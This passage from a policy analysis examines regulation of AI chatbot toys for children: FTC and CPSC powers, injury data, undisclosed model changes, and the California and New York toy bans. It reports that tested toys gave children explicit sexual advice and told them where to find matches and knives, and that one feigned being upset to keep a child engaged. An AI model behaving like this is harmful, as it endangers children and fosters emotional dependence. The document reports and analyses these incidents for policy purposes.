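But US courts have been reluctant to treat words as a dangerous product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after a long attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, had more success when she sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The two sides later agreed to settle, so no higher court decided the point.

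Neither case was about the CPSC's powers, and the agency has shown little interest in interpreting them broadly. It excluded privacy and data security from its 2018 hearing on internet-connected products. In 1992, criticism alone led Mattel to remove a phrase about math class being tough from its Teen Talk Barbie and offer to exchange the dolls.

Psychological harm fits the Federal Trade Commission's authority better, though imperfectly. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Rachel Franz of Fairplay made nearly the same point about avoidability when she told NPR that it is "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm" (Michigan Public, 2025). It is harder to argue that psychological harm is a substantial injury, because under the FTC's 1980 policy statement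 emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair".

Deception is simpler to prove. Contixo advertised its plush cat for "safe roleplay", and the cat described massacres to NBC's reporters. To act, the FTC would only have to decide whether the advertisement was true. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, but it can fine one for collecting children's data without their parents' consent. In September 2025 it acted against the robot toy maker Apitor because its app let a Chinese company collect children's locations.

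That same month the FTC began its chatbot inquiry. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children before and after release, how they enforce age limits and how they make money from engagement. Toy makers have paid to use some of these companies' models, which is a more accurate description than the claim in Gounardes's press release that several of the companies have put AI companions into toys. No toy maker received an order, so the FTC may not learn how companies such as FoloToy test their toys.

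The inquiry uses section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information without accusing anyone. (The section 6(b) that slows down the CPSC's warnings is in a different law.) Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would come out in mid-2029.

The European Union has gone further on psychological harm. Its new toy safety regulation, adopted in November 2025, requires manufacturers to assess a toy's risks before selling it. For toys with digital functions, this includes risks to children's mental health where appropriate. So a European authority could ask Alilo for an assessment that no American agency clearly has the right to demand. But the regulation doesn't define how much affection a toy can express before it becomes harmful, and most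 of its rules apply only from August 2030.

### Conversations leave no injury record

In 2006, a four-year-old boy in Minneapolis died after swallowing a charm from a bracelet. Doctors could measure the lead in his blood, and a laboratory found that the charm was almost pure lead. The CPSC also collects records from about 100 hospital emergency rooms to estimate injuries nationwide. Nobody collects equivalent data on harm from conversations with toys. A child who can't sleep after talking to a toy usually won't go to an emergency room, and if one does, the hospital record has no code for what the toy said.

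Parents can report a toy on SaferProducts.gov, but the database is for reports of injury, illness or death, or the risk of them. A parent could reasonably report a toy for telling a child where to find matches, while an explicit conversation is harder to fit into those categories.

A safety rule can fail in court without good injury data. PIRG welcomed the CPSC's ban on small, powerful magnets in 2015 as "an important step forward". A federal appeals court struck down the rule the following year, partly because the agency hadn't shown clearly enough how many injuries the magnets had caused. The CPSC didn't adopt a new rule until 2022. A rule about emotional dependence on a teddy bear would be much harder to defend, because emotional dependence, unlike a swallowed magnet, doesn't show up on an X-ray.

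California took a small step towards a record with its 2025 law on companion chatbots, which requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will be better than nothing, but the number is easy to misread. A chatbot that fails to notice a suicidal message makes no referral, so the company with the worst chatbot could report the fewest referrals.

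A more useful record would include the transcript, date and model name with each parent's complaint. Vendors such as Curio already store transcripts for a time, so they could save the relevant one when a parent complains. The CPSC would still need to remove the child's name and family details before anyone published the transcript.

### Nobody has to announce a new model

Under the rules that followed the 2008 Act, a US toy maker must retest a toy after any "material change", meaning a change in design, manufacturing or parts that could affect whether the toy meets a safety rule, as a new paint might. Even without such a change, the maker must generally retest at least once a year while production continues. Labels on the toy or packaging help trace a bad batch.

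A vendor that replaces an AI toy's language model has no such duty, because there is no conversation standard for the change to breach. It doesn't have to tell anyone about the change either. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) reports that PIRG found in 2026 that FoloToy had fixed Kumma's weak guardrails but that "it's now less transparent what AI model is powering its conversation". This makes it harder to find out why the bear became safer over the year.

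Under the EU regulation, each toy will have a digital product passport with information about its compliance. Shoppers and customs officers will be able to open it by scanning a code. A list of model changes would fit well in the passport, but the regulation doesn't require one.

A public notice of each change would cost a vendor almost nothing. The vendor might object that rivals could learn from it, or that attackers could look up a model's known weaknesses. The concern about attackers is reasonable for the full instructions but weak for the model's name, which vendors often advertise to help sell toys.

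### Testers can't look inside

Anyone can test a toy for lead by buying one and scraping off some paint, so the law doesn't need to give testers a right of access. The CPSC can inspect the factory's premises and records to check what happens there.

An AI toy's instructions, filters and test results stay with the vendor, and no US law entitles testers to see them. Protecting testers from lawsuits and closed accounts would let them keep asking questions, but wouldn't give them access to this information.

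Lawmakers could copy a rule in the EU's Digital Services Act that lets approved researchers request data from online platforms to study risks to society, including risks to minors. The rule applies only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than any maker of talking toys has. A similar rule for toys would need a different threshold, perhaps covering any toy that holds open-ended conversations with children under 13. It would also need strict privacy limits, because the most informative data are the children's own words.

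### The two state bans

California and New York have dealt with the missing standards by banning many of the toys for a few years. The table compares the text of California's SB 867, as reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). California's damages come from its 2025 chatbot law.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
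| In force | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | from 22 February 2027, for five years |
| Age of the children | under 16 | 12 and under |
| Who can sue under the law | anyone whom a violation has injured | the state attorney general |
| Money at stake | actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs | up to $15,000 a day for each violation |
| Proof of injury | needed | not needed |
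| Duty to study the toys or write a standard | none | none |

Neither law affects families who already own a toy. California bans possession only by people who intend to sell.

California's bill covered toys for children 12 or younger when Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867)* (2026). Lawmakers later raised the limit to under 18 and then lowered it to under 16. The versions on CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) also show that an earlier text covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children, while the final one covers products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for them. A seller who writes "for kids 3+" in a listing's title but sets the age at 16 to 18 has marketed the toy to three-year-olds, whatever the manufacturer intended.

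New York took its definition of a children's toy from the part of the 2008 Act that restricts phthalates. The state does not have to argue over what counts as a toy, because the CPSC and the courts have worked with that definition for years.

Both states define the banned AI by how it relates to users, not by how dangerous its answers are. In California, a "companion chatbot" gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". New York uses the definition in its AI Companions Act, which took effect in November 2025. As first enacted, that definition covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The text joins these three behaviors with "and",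 so a vendor could argue that it covers only toys that do all of them.

This could let some unsafe toys through. The Miko 3 that PIRG tested in 2025 had so little memory that it could hardly sustain a relationship, but it still told researchers where to look for matches. A vendor could remove a toy's memory and its questions about feelings, and sell it as a talking encyclopedia. That would help parents who mainly fear emotional dependence, but the toy could still tell children where to find dangerous household items.

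California also exempts three kinds of chatbot. The first is for business tasks such as customer service. The second is part of a video game, talks only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex. The third is a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant, as long as it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. Amazon's Echo Dot Kids might stay on sale under this third exemption, depending on how its assistant talks to children. A plush rabbit with the same software might have to be withdrawn from sale if a court decided that its appearance made it a companion.

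Four days of New York's maximum penalty would exceed the $50,000 annual profit that the unbranded seller in the earlier example made from its toy. But if the seller is in Shenzhen, the attorney general will have as much trouble collecting a fine as the CPSC has arranging a recall.

It would be easier to sue a large shop in New York, but the law's wording may make this difficult. The ban applies to any person or company that sells a chatbot toy, but the enforcement section lets the attorney general sue an "operator", defined as someone who "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". FoloToy easily fits this definition. Amazon might argue that it provides only the toy and that FoloToy provides the companion. One more word in the definition would have prevented this argument, but a judge may well reject it anyway, since a ban on sales that exempted shops would make little sense.

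### What the test reports contributed

Lawmakers in both states relied on testers for their examples. A California State Assembly committee paper mentions toys that gave children "explicit BDSM advice" and tips on finding knives and matches, a description that closely fits Kumma. It cites these alongside Sewell Setzer's death and argues that "this same technology" is now going into toys.

In New York, the governor's office cited tests by "a national consumer watchdog", and the Guardian identified the report as PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland*, according to Bot Mutiny. Hughes links the findings to the November 2026 edition. But the state Senate passed the bill on 2 June, so that edition could have influenced only the governor's decision to sign it. The details in her release, such as toys for ages 3 to 12 and a toy that acted upset when a child had to leave, match the 2025 edition at least as well.

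The 2025 tests probably helped to pass both laws. The timing fits, since Padilla introduced his bill less than eight weeks after PIRG's report on Kumma. But it is impossible to say how much the tests helped, because lawmakers were also worried about chatbots in general. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's ban on the same day as other bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

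PIRG was also not neutral, since its California group, CALPIRG, supported the bill, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. This doesn't make the recordings of Kumma any less real. But when Padilla introduced his bill, PIRG had fully tested only three AI toys and published results for a fourth, and lawmakers used findings like these to ban a whole category. In 2007, by contrast, the CPSC had measured lead in many toys before Congress acted.

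### The case for a ban and the case against

Supporters of a ban want rules in place before the products are sold. In a fact sheet, Children Now (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored California's bill, calls existing toy rules outdated, asks for four years to modernise them, and argues that children shouldn't be "experimental subjects" for new products. This is persuasive for young children, because they lose little by waiting. They can play with ordinary toys in the meantime, and if AI toys turn out to slow speech development, the children who used them can't get those years back.

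PIRG reached this position gradually. In December 2025 it asked regulators to enforce the consumer protection and privacy laws "that do already apply to AI products", according to The National (2025). A year later PIRG's R.J. Cross welcomed New York's law because it is a pause, not a permanent ban, and told Giella that there could be room for toys that are "really educational tools". Some companies have decided without waiting for a law. Sesame Workshop's chief executive has ruled out an AI-powered Elmo because it could compete with a young child's connection to adults.

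The Toy Association opposes moratoriums and would rather study the toys. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, calls the Californian approach "overly broad" in *Reason Foundation's California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It argues that the ban would deny children useful technology and discourage investment. The ban's breadth is a problem because it treats Kumma, which FoloToy repaired, the same as Alilo's rabbit, which failed twice, so neither vendor can return to the California market by making a safer companion. The claim that the toys benefit children is weaker for now, because hardly anyone has studied whether children learn anything from them.

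Critics could make a better argument from the laws' wording, because neither law exempts research. New York forbids anyone to "distribute" a chatbot toy in the state, which could cover a university that hands them out for a study. California forbids anyone to manufacture one, so Mattel, which has its headquarters there, might have to build even its prototypes elsewhere. If the pause is meant to allow time to learn how to make the toys safe, banning the research works against that purpose.

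Neither toy ban covers chatbots that children use on a tablet. A ten-year-old who can't have an AI bear might use a parent's ChatGPT account instead. Other laws in both states limit what chatbots may do with minors, but they depend on the company knowing that the user is a child, which is easier to infer with a teddy bear than with a general-purpose chatbot.

Toy makers might also challenge these laws in court. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to minors, because games are protected speech. California could answer that its toy law bans a kind of product, whatever the product says. The Dispute Index had found no challenge to New York's law by 26 November.

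The weakest part of both laws is that neither requires anyone to study the toys or develop safety rules during the ban. Padilla's stated purpose was "to allow time for safety regulations to be developed", according to the California State Senate, but his law doesn't tell any agency to develop them. The New York State Senate's first version of its bill had a section headed "Interagency study", but the amended bill that became law doesn't. Gounardes's press release of 2 June still described a task force of four state bodies that would study the toys during the ban.

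The states could still order a study, or Congress could legislate instead. Members of Congress have introduced a bill on AI toys, while a Maryland bill to regulate them died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. The CPSC needed more than three years to introduce lead tests after 2008, even though it started with a numerical limit and an established way to measure lead. California's ban ends on 1 January 2031, whether or not anyone has written a standard by then.
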